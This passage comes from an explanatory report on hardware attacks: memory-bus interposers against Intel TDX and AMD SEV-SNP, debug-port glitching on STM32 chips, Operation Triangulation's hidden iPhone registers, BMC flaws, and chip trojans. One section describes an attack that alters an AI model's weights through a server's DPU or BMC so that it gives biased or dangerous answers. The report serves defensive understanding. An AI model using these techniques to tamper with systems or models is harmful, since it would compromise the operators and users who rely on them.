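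DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes this kind of redirection impractical. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google got around the problem with DDRop, an interposer that discards writes. It makes a write command look faulty, so the memory module ignores it, and blocks the error message that would have warned the processor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per device when making ten, excluding labour and research costs.

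On Intel TDX, this gave the researchers control of protected virtual machines. As in a Rowhammer attack, they targeted the page tables, which decide what memory a program can reach. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. Before using a piece of memory for a new table, the firmware fills it with empty entries. The researchers placed their own data there in advance and had the interposer discard the firmware's writes, so the firmware used a table that contained their entries. This let a virtual machine they controlled reach any address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step worked every time.

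They used it in two ways. The first was to read another customer's memory by switching that customer's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can inspect everything. The setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so the researchers could not choose its value, but anything they wrote there decrypted to random data that had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. After copying the victim's data, the researchers put the original ciphertext back, and the victim continued to run without any sign of the attack.

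The researchers also forged the launch measurement, the fingerprint that tells a customer what software a virtual machine started with. This time they attacked their own virtual machine. The processor encrypted whatever they wrote with that machine's key, so they could write an exact value. They replaced the fingerprint with that of a trustworthy program, and TDX signed it. A virtual machine with a hidden backdoor could therefore pass attestation. The forgery works only on a server fitted with an interposer, whereas a key stolen with TEE.fail can be used without one.

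TDX also has an optional cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a check code with the data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read the victim's memory and switched on debug mode only in the default mode, which lacks these codes. The optional mode should stop one virtual machine from corrupting another's data, but it does not stop the forged measurement. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, although AMD's processors do not check freshness either.

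| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Reading and changing SGX memory |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Control of protected machines on TDX; less on AMD |

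### The access these attacks need

All four attacks require the attacker to already control the server's software, including the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Someone must also open the server and fit the interposer. With DDRop, this takes one visit of a few minutes and the rest of the attack happens in software, so a technician who knows nothing about the attack can fit the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access ordered by the police or a government.

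A dishonest cloud company would easily meet these conditions, but people locked out of a machine's software would not, even if they were standing next to it. They could fit an interposer, but TEE.fail, for example, relies on the operating system to put the right data on the right wires at the right time. If the server did not encrypt its memory, the interposer could record readable data without help from the software, though it would be hard to find anything useful in so much traffic. The four attacks do not address that case because they all target encrypted memory.

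### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they consider physical attacks outside the threat model of these products. In reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 paper on the limits of its server memory encryption. The encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, so Intel did not plan to list the attacks as a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the DDR5 attack did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies took the same position on DDRop.

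The researchers reply that customers buy TEEs for protection from whoever holds the server, who can also open it. Chuang and colleagues think the gap is widest in cryptocurrency networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation. The owner may keep the computer at home, with ample time to attach equipment, and is often the person the TEE is supposed to keep out.

The makers and their customers have also described the protection more broadly than the technical documents do. Valamehr (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, on Intel's website, that such technologies aim to protect workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". A malicious insider at a data centre may well have physical access to the servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* gives other examples. Anthropic wrote that the TEEs it was considering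 for private chats include protection against physical attacks, Meta listed people with physical access among those a TEE keeps out, and Microsoft's marketing did not mention that physical attacks are excluded.

The makers' position is consistent with their own specifications, and a TEE still helps against a hacker who remotely takes over the cloud company's software. But a customer who doesn't trust the company itself needs to know about the exclusion before buying.

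Which attacks the makers consider in scope also affects which flaws they fix. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, malicious start-up firmware makes the processor discard writes that should set up the protection, which lets the attacker read protected memory and forge attestation. The result resembles DDRop's on Intel, but AMD treated Fabricked as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

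AMD has occasionally fixed problems outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes, as an extra precaution, for another physical attack, which could let someone run code on its security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. So the threat model isn't the only reason the interposer attacks remain unfixed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with a microcode update.

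### Remedies and their costs

A counter for each block of memory would close both gaps. The processor would increase the counter at every write and use it in the encryption, so the same data would be encrypted differently each time. It would also use the counter in a check code stored with the data, so an old value would fail the check.

The counters are far too large to fit inside a processor. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of memory needs 128 GB of counters. They have to go in main memory, where an interposer could discard their updates as well. The processor therefore needs a second set of counters to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and so on until the last set is small enough to stay inside the chip.

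In this example each set is an eighth the size of the one before, so the counters add up to

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{512} + \dots = \frac{1}{7}$$

of the protected memory, or about 14%. Covering 1 TB takes about 12 levels of counters, compared with 8 for 512 MB. Each read may have to check several levels, and each write has to update them, which slows the memory down. Real designs can pack the counters more tightly and keep recently used ones in the cache, but the burden still grows with the size of the memory. Chuang and colleagues regard combining strong protection with large memories as an open research problem.

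Owners of servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, or Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, can already turn on cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommends against attacks like Battering RAM. It would have blocked the most damaging use of DDRop, but it does not provide freshness.

Another approach is to protect the connection between the processor and the memory module. *SecDDR* (2022) describes a design in which the two use a shared secret key to authenticate the traffic between them, so an interposer could not alter it unnoticed. The processor also checks the module's identity when the server starts, which adds a few seconds. Memory makers would have to build a key and extra circuits into every module, so owners would need new modules and processors that support them.

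A check at start-up can miss an interposer. TEE.fail's equipment slowed the memory, so a server that refused to run with unusually slow memory might have caught it. But DDRop's interposer runs at full speed. Battering RAM's acts like ordinary wiring while the server starts and redirects addresses only later, so it passes start-up checks. The cloud company also controls the BIOS, so a customer who distrusts the company could rely on the check only if the processor's own trusted firmware carried it out.

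TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a separate line of chips that AMD plans to sell for defence and industrial equipment. A layer of sensors on the back of each chip detects tampering and stops the chip from starting. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. These are not server processors, and sensors on the chip would not detect a device in a memory slot.

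For now, most practical advice concerns the server's location. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency networks are introducing checks that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Intel likewise suggests that owners use the certificates in their attestations to show which machines are theirs. These measures need no new hardware and would stop someone from attacking a server at home. But the customer must again trust the data centre's staff, who could fit an interposer during routine maintenance.

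## Debug ports and management controllers

A debug port is designed to let someone outside a chip see and control what happens inside it, unlike the wires that interposers tap, which are meant only for the processor and its memory. Engineers need this access to develop and test a product, and the maker is supposed to lock the port before selling it.

The best-known debug port is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which developed it in the 1980s to check the solder joints on circuit boards. Chip designers now use the same few pins for debugging. An engineer who connects an adapter can pause the processor between two instructions, read or change anything in its memory, and let it continue. Serial Wire Debug does much the same on Arm chips with fewer wires. Many Intel processors since about 2015 also have a feature called Direct Connect Interface, which allows debugging over an ordinary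 USB 3 port without opening the case. PC makers normally ship machines with it switched off.

A serial console is a simpler connection, over which a device prints text messages as it starts and an engineer can type commands. If the maker leaves it active, anyone who attaches a cable to the right pins gets a login prompt, or sometimes an administrator's command line with no password.

The consequences of an open debug port are most serious in microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that run robots, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Schink, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Door to my Secrets, but don’t Forget to Glitch*, point out that a microcontroller often keeps its firmware, passwords and encryption keys together in its flash memory. An open debug port exposes all of them. If every unit has the same key, someone who reads it from one device on a workbench may be able to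 use it against the others over a network.

### How makers lock the ports

The most thorough lock for a debug port is a fuse that permanently disables it, but then neither the product maker nor the chip manufacturer can use the port to find out why a returned product failed.

A maker can instead protect the port with a password or a cryptographic key, which keeps it available to authorised engineers. The maker then has to keep the secret safe for as long as the product is in use, and one leak unlocks the port on every device that shares it.

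Many microcontrollers use readout protection, which restricts the debug port in steps. *SECGlitcher (Part 1)*, a study by Hechenberger and Robertz from the security company SEC Consult, describes the three levels on the STM32, a cheap and very common family of chips from STMicroelectronics.

| Level | What someone at the debug port can do | Way back to a lower level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read and change everything | Already the lowest |
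| 1 | Read working memory, but not the firmware in flash memory | Returning to level 0 erases the flash memory |
| 2 | Nothing, because the port is off | None, by design |

Level 1 is a compromise that lets an engineer unlock a faulty device and examine the chip. The chip erases its firmware and keys before it unlocks, so a thief who unlocks it should find neither.

### How the locks fail

Schink and colleagues list several reasons why many products never reach the highest level of protection. Some microcontrollers have no way to turn the debug port off completely. Some makers leave limited access so that they can analyse failures. Others buy part of their firmware from another company and use a feature that lets developers work on the chip but not copy that company's code. This feature needs the debug port.

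Limiting access to the debug port has proved weak protection even when attackers do not physically disturb the chip. On one family of chips, the port stayed open briefly after power-on even with protection enabled, which let researchers copy the whole flash memory within minutes. On others, researchers worked out protected code by watching how the chip's state changed as it ran each instruction. Where the chip cannot turn off its port, Schink and colleagues see no proper countermeasure to some of these attacks.

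An attacker can also reactivate a debug port that the maker has turned off. An STM32 copies its protection level from flash memory each time it starts. One stored value means level 2, another means level 0, and the chip treats anything else as level 1. The designers presumably wanted a chip with a damaged setting to remain usable without becoming fully open. But a fault during start-up can corrupt the copy, so that a level 2 chip starts at level 1 with its debug port working. According to Schink and colleagues, an attacker can repeat this practically without limit and with little risk of damaging the chip.

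The attacker still has to get past level 1. Hechenberger and Robertz did this on an STM32 development board, again by injecting faults, and copied about 155 kilobytes of protected firmware overnight, including a test password. At that rate, copying the chip's full two megabytes would take almost two weeks. They concluded that users must regard the STM32 series as insecure even with readout protection on. In the best-known use of the weakness, which was benign, the engineer Joe Grand recovered $2 million in cryptocurrency from a locked hardware wallet in 2022, building on work that Kraken Security Labs had published in 2020.

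Schink and colleagues studied another way past level 1, in which a fault stops the chip from erasing its flash memory when it unlocks. The attack worked on chips from several manufacturers. But a failed attempt can erase the data or ruin the chip, which matters if the attacker has only one device and wants the key inside it.

Software can do little about this, because the error occurs in circuits that act before the product's firmware runs or outside its control. Schink and colleagues write that makers can hardly add countermeasures afterwards and that updates to such devices are difficult to deliver anyway. They advise companies to consider these attacks when choosing a chip.

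### Operation Triangulation

A chip can also contain debug features that its maker has never documented. Outsiders cannot check whether such a feature is locked, because they do not know it exists.

In 2023 the security company Kaspersky found spyware on the iPhones of some of its own staff and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that the campaign is thought to have begun in 2019. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the company's researchers, called it the most sophisticated attack they had ever seen. The attack required no physical access, and the phone's owner did not have to tap anything.

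1. The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed without showing anything. A bug in how the phone handled fonts let the attackers run code.
2. That code started a program of about 11,000 lines, which used a bug in the kernel to read and write all of the phone's memory.
3. The program used undocumented hardware registers to get past a protection built into the processor, and so gained full control.
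4. It erased its traces and opened an invisible browser window. A web page checked that the phone belonged to an intended victim before sending the code that eventually installed the spyware.

On many computers, the kernel bug would have been enough. Recent iPhones also have a Page Protection Layer, which lets only a small, separate part of the kernel change the page tables. The processor enforces this, so an attacker who can write to the rest of the kernel's memory still cannot change the page tables.

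Software controls a hardware component by writing to its registers, small storage locations that each have an address. The attackers wrote data, a destination address and a short check code to a particular set of registers, and the chip wrote the data to that address without applying the protection. They mainly used this to change page table entries.

Larin found no mention of the registers in Apple's firmware, its published source code or the files that tell the operating system what hardware a device contains. The registers' addresses were close to those of a small processor that helps run the graphics circuits, and that processor crashed when he tried to use the registers, which confirmed that they belonged to it. The feature exists in Apple's A12 to A16 phone chips and in the M1 chip for Macs.

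Larin and colleagues first thought the check code was a simple secret that kept outsiders from using the feature. In January 2024 the hardware researcher Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code. A cache stores check bits along with its data, so a tool that writes directly into the cache has to supply them. The registers are therefore probably for testing the cache.

Nobody outside the operation knows how the attackers learned about it. They could have found it by experiment, but they would have had to suspect that the feature existed, locate the registers, and work out the code and the order of the steps. Apple may also have revealed it by mistake in an earlier release. Larin had once benefited from something similar in the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles. Sony had stopped using certain registers but left them working, and he used them to copy the drives' firmware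 and run his own code.

### How Apple closed it

Kaspersky (2023) says it reported the hardware feature to Apple, which then mitigated it. The fix came in iOS 16.6, and iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* dates it to July 2023.

A program can reach a hardware register only if the operating system enters the register's address in the page tables. The iPhone's kernel first checks the address against a list of hardware address ranges. Apple's fix added the two ranges that contain the registers the attackers used, so that the kernel could refuse programs access to them. Other entries on the list have names that describe the hardware, but Apple disguised the names of these two, so the fix does not reveal what the registers are for.

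The registers are presumably still in every affected chip, but a software patch was enough because attackers had to go through software to reach them. That kind of patch would not stop a voltage glitch or Rowhammer, because in those attacks there is no forbidden address for the operating system to block.

The patch also depends on the kernel enforcing the list, so a new bug that let an attacker get around the list could make the registers useful again. On phones with an A12 or A13 chip, someone holding the phone can use the usbliter8 flaw to run code before the kernel loads. The list would probably not stop them, although they would have less need of the registers by then.

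Apple was well placed to make this repair because it designs both the chip and the operating system and sends updates straight to its customers, whereas AMD's fix for EntrySign had to go through the makers of each computer. But Apple could block the registers only after it learned that attackers were using them. By then the campaign may have been running for four years, though the hardware trick may be more recent.

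### The computer that manages the server

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the circuit board with its own processor, memory and firmware. Data centres can have thousands of servers, and BMCs save staff from walking to each one that stops responding. A BMC runs whenever the server is connected to power, even if the server is switched off. An administrator can use it remotely to turn the server on or off, see its screen, type as if at its keyboard, install a different operating system or update the BIOS.

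The baseboard management controller (BMC) can control a server independently of its operating system. The operating system cannot block a restart that the BMC triggers, and security software running in the operating system cannot monitor what happens inside the BMC. Someone who controls the BMC can start the server from another disk and bypass the installed system.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) gives a person on the network much of the power of a technician standing at the machine. The BMC usually has its own network socket, and careful operators connect it to a separate network that only administrators can reach. An attacker who gets onto that network needs only a password or a flaw in the BMC's login to reach its controls. A person in the room can plug a cable into the same socket, and some servers have a switch inside the case that lets a technician in without the password.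 The server's operating system can often communicate with the BMC, so an intruder who has taken over the operating system may also be able to get into the BMC.

BMC firmware has a poor security record. Nvidia's security researchers examined a package that many modern data-centre servers use. Without access to the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits. They also confirmed that the login process still had a weakness that had been public since 2013. It gives a user's password hash to anyone who knows a valid username, and that person can then try to guess the password offline.

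Attackers have exploited flaws of this kind outside the laboratory, but nobody has confirmed such attacks using Rowhammer. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let an attacker skip the login in BMC firmware from AMI, a major supplier. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

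An attacker who has got into a BMC may be hard to remove. A press release from the security company Binarly describes two flaws in BMCs from the server maker Supermicro that let an attacker install malicious firmware. The firmware can remain after a server is wiped and its operating system reinstalled, so a cloud company could pass an infected machine to its next customer. Binarly sells tools that look for such problems, but its claim that the firmware can survive follows from the design, since reinstalling an operating system does not touch the BMC's separate storage.

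All these flaws are in firmware, so manufacturers can fix them with updates, but the updates tend to arrive as slowly as BIOS updates do.

### Changing an AI model through the management hardware

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do to an AI model from this position. The company's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says Nvidia was its partner in the work. Eclypsium tested the attack on an Nvidia platform, but the researchers think it could also apply to other makers' hardware, according to a CNN story that Scripps News carried.

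The attack uses a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC). A DPU is a small computer on a server's network card that takes over networking, encryption and some security tasks from the main processor. Like many devices in a server, it can read and write main memory directly, which is faster than having the processor copy everything. In an earlier talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov showed how to bypass secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, install code that loads before the DPU's operating system, and then attack the memory of the server the DPU was supposed to protect.

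In the new demonstration, an attacker with access to the DPU changed a model's weights in memory while the model was in use. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a user with chest pain got advice from a model to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

An attacker who can write to memory directly has far more control than Rowhammer gives. They can set any weight to any value, so the model can still answer normally except on the subjects they care about. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes examples from Eclypsium's report, including a model that favours insecure choices when it writes code. The attacker would still have to work out which weights to change, and Eclypsium describes a targeted attack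 of this kind as within reach of states such as China, Russia and the US.

Nvidia did not dispute the result. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. The spokesperson also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. These include the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to main memory. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor whom CNN asked to review the findings, considered them credible and said the attack is fundamentally the same as any other in which a device reads or writes memory directly.

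The demonstration therefore shows a configuration problem rather than a flaw that only new hardware can fix. The attacker needed access to the network that connects to the DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. An operator can turn those settings on and keep the network separate. Manufacturers can also patch bugs that let an attacker in. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*, for example, reported updates for flaws in Nvidia's BlueField and its DGX AI systems, with no known attacks at the time.

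Whether operators do these things is less certain. The IOMMU is off by default, according to the press report on Schneier on Security, and Eclypsium told CNN that the protection depends on how customers configure and use the controls.

Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that a survey by the security company Lava between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose monitoring service, which belongs on an internal network, was open to the internet without a password. The servers contained over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to almost 300 organisations. An attacker could crash the service but, unlike a BMC, it gave no control over the machines. About a quarter of the servers also exposed a debugging feature of the monitoring program. Lava first blamed the operators for this, but then found that Nvidia's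 official package exposed the feature by default.

A separate survey of network hardware in the same research found servers that revealed their BIOS details to anyone who queried them. An attacker could use that information to look up known firmware flaws.

Switching on the memory protections may not be enough if the attacker already controls the BMC. On many servers the BMC can change BIOS settings, so the attacker might be able to switch off the IOMMU. The change would take effect only after a restart, which an attentive operator could notice. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, whom CNN also consulted, thinks the solutions have to start "much deeper in the stack". One existing measure of that kind has the server's hardware check the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts, as secure start-up does for the operating system. In the summer of 2026, security researcher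 HD Moore disclosed several new BMC vulnerabilities, which CNN reports offer a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked.

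## Hardware implants and built-in backdoors

Most of the weaknesses described so far were accidents or side effects of a design, but an attacker can also plant one on purpose. A hardware implant is a component or circuit that somebody secretly adds to a device to gain access. Researchers call an implant inside a chip a hardware trojan. A backdoor is any hidden way past a device's normal checks, and the device's maker may have built it in.

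### When an implant can enter

A computer passes through many hands before anyone switches it on, and each handover is an opportunity to tamper with it. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) list several ways a chip could be compromised during design alone, including through a malicious employee, a hacker, or a design block bought from another company.

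| Stage | Who could do it | Skill | How someone might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An engineer at the chip company or one of its suppliers | Expert knowledge of that chip | Reviewing the design files, which outsiders rarely see |
| Chip manufacture | Staff at the chip factory | Expert; the change must fit into a finished layout | Taking sample chips apart and comparing them with the design |
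| Board assembly | A factory worker, manager or subcontractor | Electronics engineering | Comparing boards with the maker's drawings or a trusted board |
| Shipping | Anyone who can divert a parcel unnoticed, most likely a state | Much preparation, then quick fitting | Signs of opening; comparison with a trusted unit |
| Visit to the installed machine | Anyone who can reach it | Little, if the device is ready-made and plugs in | Inspections, cameras and entry records |

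A change made at the design stage reaches every chip sold and is very hard to notice, but the attacker cannot choose who buys the chips. Tampering with a parcel or an installed machine hits the intended target, but it leaves a foreign object that someone may find. According to Maass, in *Core Secrets*, US National Security Agency (NSA) documents separate these two kinds of tampering, distinguishing operations that modify equipment in a target's supply chain from covert "field activities".

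### The NSA's catalogue

The best evidence that governments use implants is an internal NSA catalogue, dated 2008 and 2009, from which the agency's hacking unit could order spying tools. The German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of it in December 2013. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) reports prices from nothing to $250,000. A monitor cable that let the NSA see what was on the screen cost $30. USB plugs with a hidden radio came in packs of 50 for over $1 million, or about $20,000 each.

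Many of the tools were software. The NSA's developers liked to hide it in the BIOS, where it survived even if the owner erased the disk and installed a new operating system. Other programs hid in the firmware of hard drives. One entry, for Dell servers, combined software with hardware. Someone fitted a small device to the processor's JTAG debug port, which is meant for engineers, while the server was in transit. The device used the port to install spying software whenever the server started.

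Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the catalogue. The catalogue is probably genuine, because a group called the Shadow Brokers later leaked software whose names matched entries in it. Appelbaum and colleagues found no sign that the makers of the targeted products had helped or even knew. Cisco, whose network equipment appears in the catalogue, said it does not work with any government to modify its equipment. The catalogue shows what the agency could do around 2008, and the agency's current tools are unknown.

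The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, a leaked report from June 2010, describes how the agency tampers with shipments. Staff open a parcel carefully, install a beacon (an implant that contacts the agency over the network), repack the device and send it on to the customer. The report calls these operations some of the hacking unit's most productive because they "pre-position access points into hard target networks". One beacon first made contact several months after the NSA planted it, and the agency then used it to explore the target's network.

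The report included photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document named no specific products or techniques, so it gave the company nothing to fix. Cisco instead began sending some equipment to decoy addresses. This should help when interceptors select parcels by customer name, but not when they open everything.

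Criminals use such devices too. *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, another Der Spiegel article, reprinted by Transcend Media Service, reports that the same kind of modified USB plug played a role in a drug-smuggling case at the port of Antwerp.

### The dispute over Supermicro

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported a much larger operation. It claimed that Chinese agents had made factories add tiny chips to motherboards for servers sold by Supermicro, a US company. According to Fortune (2018), Bloomberg's sources said the chips let spies modify the operating system and control the servers remotely. Apple had supposedly found the chips in 2015, as had security experts Amazon hired to examine the servers of Elemental, a company it was about to buy. The servers had also reached US Defense Department data centres. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources, including three senior people at Apple, according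 to SiliconANGLE's *Bloomberg claims China planted spy chips in servers used by Apple* (2018).

The companies denied the story in specific terms. Amazon said it was untrue that it had known of malicious chips or worked with the FBI on them, and Supermicro said no government agency had ever contacted it about the matter, according to AIwire (2018). Apple's head of information security told Congress in writing that the company had never found malicious chips in any server, and had neither alerted the FBI nor heard from it about such an investigation, according to The Verge (2018). The Chinese government also denied the story. In December, an outside audit of old and new Supermicro motherboards found no evidence of malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018), though this does not rule out chips in boards the audit did not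 examine.

Bloomberg stood by its article, but nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged chips. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that if someone had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. He added that there are easier and less obvious ways to backdoor such equipment. For example, an attacker can use the flaws in server management controllers (BMCs) without leaving anything on the board.

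The lack of a photograph of the chip is strong evidence against a mass operation, because many people handle servers and could have looked for it. It is weaker evidence against an operation that altered a few boards sent to one customer, which is how the NSA worked.

Later demonstrations showed that the technique itself is feasible. At a hacker conference in Germany in December 2018, Trammell Hudson presented a working implant for a Supermicro board that gave it control of the BMC, as Bloomberg had described. In 2019 Monta Elkins added a chip the size of a fingernail to a Cisco firewall, using about $200 of equipment. When the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator at the serial console and created an account for the attacker. Elkins worked at home, so an implant on a circuit board does not require the resources of a state, though getting it into a chosen data centre unnoticed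 is probably harder than building it.

### Changes inside a chip

An inspector can find a foreign component on a circuit board by comparing the board with a trusted one. Changes inside a chip are much smaller, and two research projects show how little an attacker needs to alter.

Becker and colleagues made a hardware trojan by altering the dopants in a few existing transistors, without changing any wires or adding transistors. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that manufacturers mix into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. A factory that uses the wrong dopant in these transistors can fix part of a circuit permanently at 0 or 1. Threatpost's *researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* quotes the team's explanation that the altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers", so even a detailed comparison with a trusted chip under an optical microscope does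 not reveal it.

"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" (2013) describes how altering the doping of some transistors could weaken the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption keys come from such generators, so an attacker gains a lot by making their output predictable. If the change fixes all but 32 bits of the generator's internal state, the output still looks random, but only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sequences are possible. A computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in just over four seconds.

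A year later another team showed that changed dopants do become visible under an electron microscope, once someone has removed the chip's layers down to the contacts of the transistors. Inspecting a chip to that depth costs an estimated 16 times as much as stopping at the wiring. Building a trojan from changed dopants makes it hard to include a trigger, a circuit that keeps the trojan inactive until the attacker wants it. Without a trigger the fault is always present, so tests of the finished chip are more likely to expose it.

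Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, accepted a slightly more visible change in return for a good trigger. They built a processor with one extra gate, a tiny circuit containing a capacitor that collects a little charge each time a certain wire in the processor switches. The rise in voltage at each switch is

$$\Delta V = \frac{C_{unit}}{C_{unit}+C_{main}}\,(V_{DD}-V_0)$$

where *C_main* is the collecting capacitor, *C_unit* a smaller one that feeds it, *V_DD* the supply voltage and *V_0* the voltage already reached. Suppose the fraction is one tenth and the supply is 1 volt. The first switch adds 0.1 volts, the next 0.09, and after seven the capacitor holds 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52 volts. If the trigger fires at half a volt, seven quick switches set it off. The charge also leaks away within microseconds, so the same seven switches spread over a longer time do nothing.

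Yang and colleagues chose a wire that rarely switches in normal use but that a specially written program can make switch rapidly. When the trigger fires, it changes the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system, which gives the attacker's program full control. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five benchmark programs never set it off.

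### Why ordinary tests miss them

Chip makers test whether a chip gives correct answers. The backdoored processor in A2 gives correct answers until a program produces the right activity on one wire, and a tester who doesn't know about this trigger has almost no chance of setting it off. Even if a test did set it off and gained the operating system's privileges, it would probably still pass, because most programs run the same way with or without those privileges.

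Measuring power or timing does little to reveal the trigger either. In the team's simulations, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor used between 6 and 24 milliwatts depending on the program. It delayed the wire by about 1.2 picoseconds in a clock period of roughly 4,000 picoseconds. Under a microscope, the extra gate looks almost the same as the other 100,000 gates.

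The team demonstrated the attack only on an open-source processor about as complex as a mid-range Arm chip, and it had laid out the chip itself. A dishonest factory would receive only a drawing of unlabelled shapes, though the team did find the right bit in an unlabelled version of its own design. The team expected a modern PC processor to offer more places to hide a trigger but did not try one. The attacker also has to run a program on the machine, as with Rowhammer and Spectre.

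Yang and colleagues considered existing defences, such as filling a chip's empty space so that there is no room for an extra gate. This makes the chip slower and more expensive, and an attacker could replace any filler that serves no purpose. Another defence is to have one factory make the transistors and a trusted one add some of the wiring, but other researchers found that up to 96% of the missing wires could be worked out anyway. Yang and colleagues instead recommended adding trusted circuits that check whether the rest of the chip behaves as specified. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) later proposed a way for a chip to detect triggers like A2's.

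Imaging has worked better than the A2 paper suggested. In 2023 a team in Bochum, which included Christof Paar from the doping study, photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared them with the original design files. The team had made 40 small changes to the files to imitate trojans, and a computer found 37. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres, and the processors in current AI servers are made with much finer technology. The method also destroys each chip it checks, so it cannot establish with certainty that the chips still in service are clean. An owner without the design files cannot use it.

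It is unknown whether anyone has used such a trojan. Becker and colleagues (2014) wrote in a longer version of their paper that nobody had reported one in practice.

### A backdoor or a feature?

An unexpected function in a chip may not be an attack. VIA marketed its older C3 processor for cash machines, shop tills, industrial controls and medical equipment. Domas (2018), in *GOD MODE unlocked*, reported that the chip contained a hidden second instruction set, reached through one obscure instruction, that ignored the processor's memory protections and privilege checks. On some machines it was on by default, so any ordinary program could take over the operating system. According to Wagenseil, in *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs*, Domas found it by having a small group of computers try instructions automatically for three weeks.

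Critics replied that the feature was fully documented, as Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* reported. They were partly right. A datasheet that VIA (2004) published fourteen years earlier describes an "alternate instruction set" for testing and special uses, and says that it can bypass memory checks and use privileged functions from any program. But VIA did not list the instructions themselves, because the feature is "not documented for general usage", and asked anyone who needed them to contact the company. The datasheet gives the default setting as off but says that actual settings may differ between versions, so a reader could not tell from it whether the feature was on in their own machine.

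In *project:rosenbridge*, where Domas published his tools, he calls the feature a backdoor but writes that VIA probably created it in good faith and left it on by mistake in some early versions.

The documents seem to show that VIA was not planting a secret backdoor, since a company doing so would hardly describe it in a datasheet. They do little to protect the owner of an affected cash machine, because a program can use the feature whatever VIA intended. But publication let operating-system developers learn of the feature and switch it off at start-up, as the Windows kernel did. By contrast, Apple could not block the undocumented registers used in Operation Triangulation until Kaspersky reported them. Domas's fix also switches the VIA feature off at start-up, but an attacker who already controls the operating system can turn it on again.

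### Accusations in 2025

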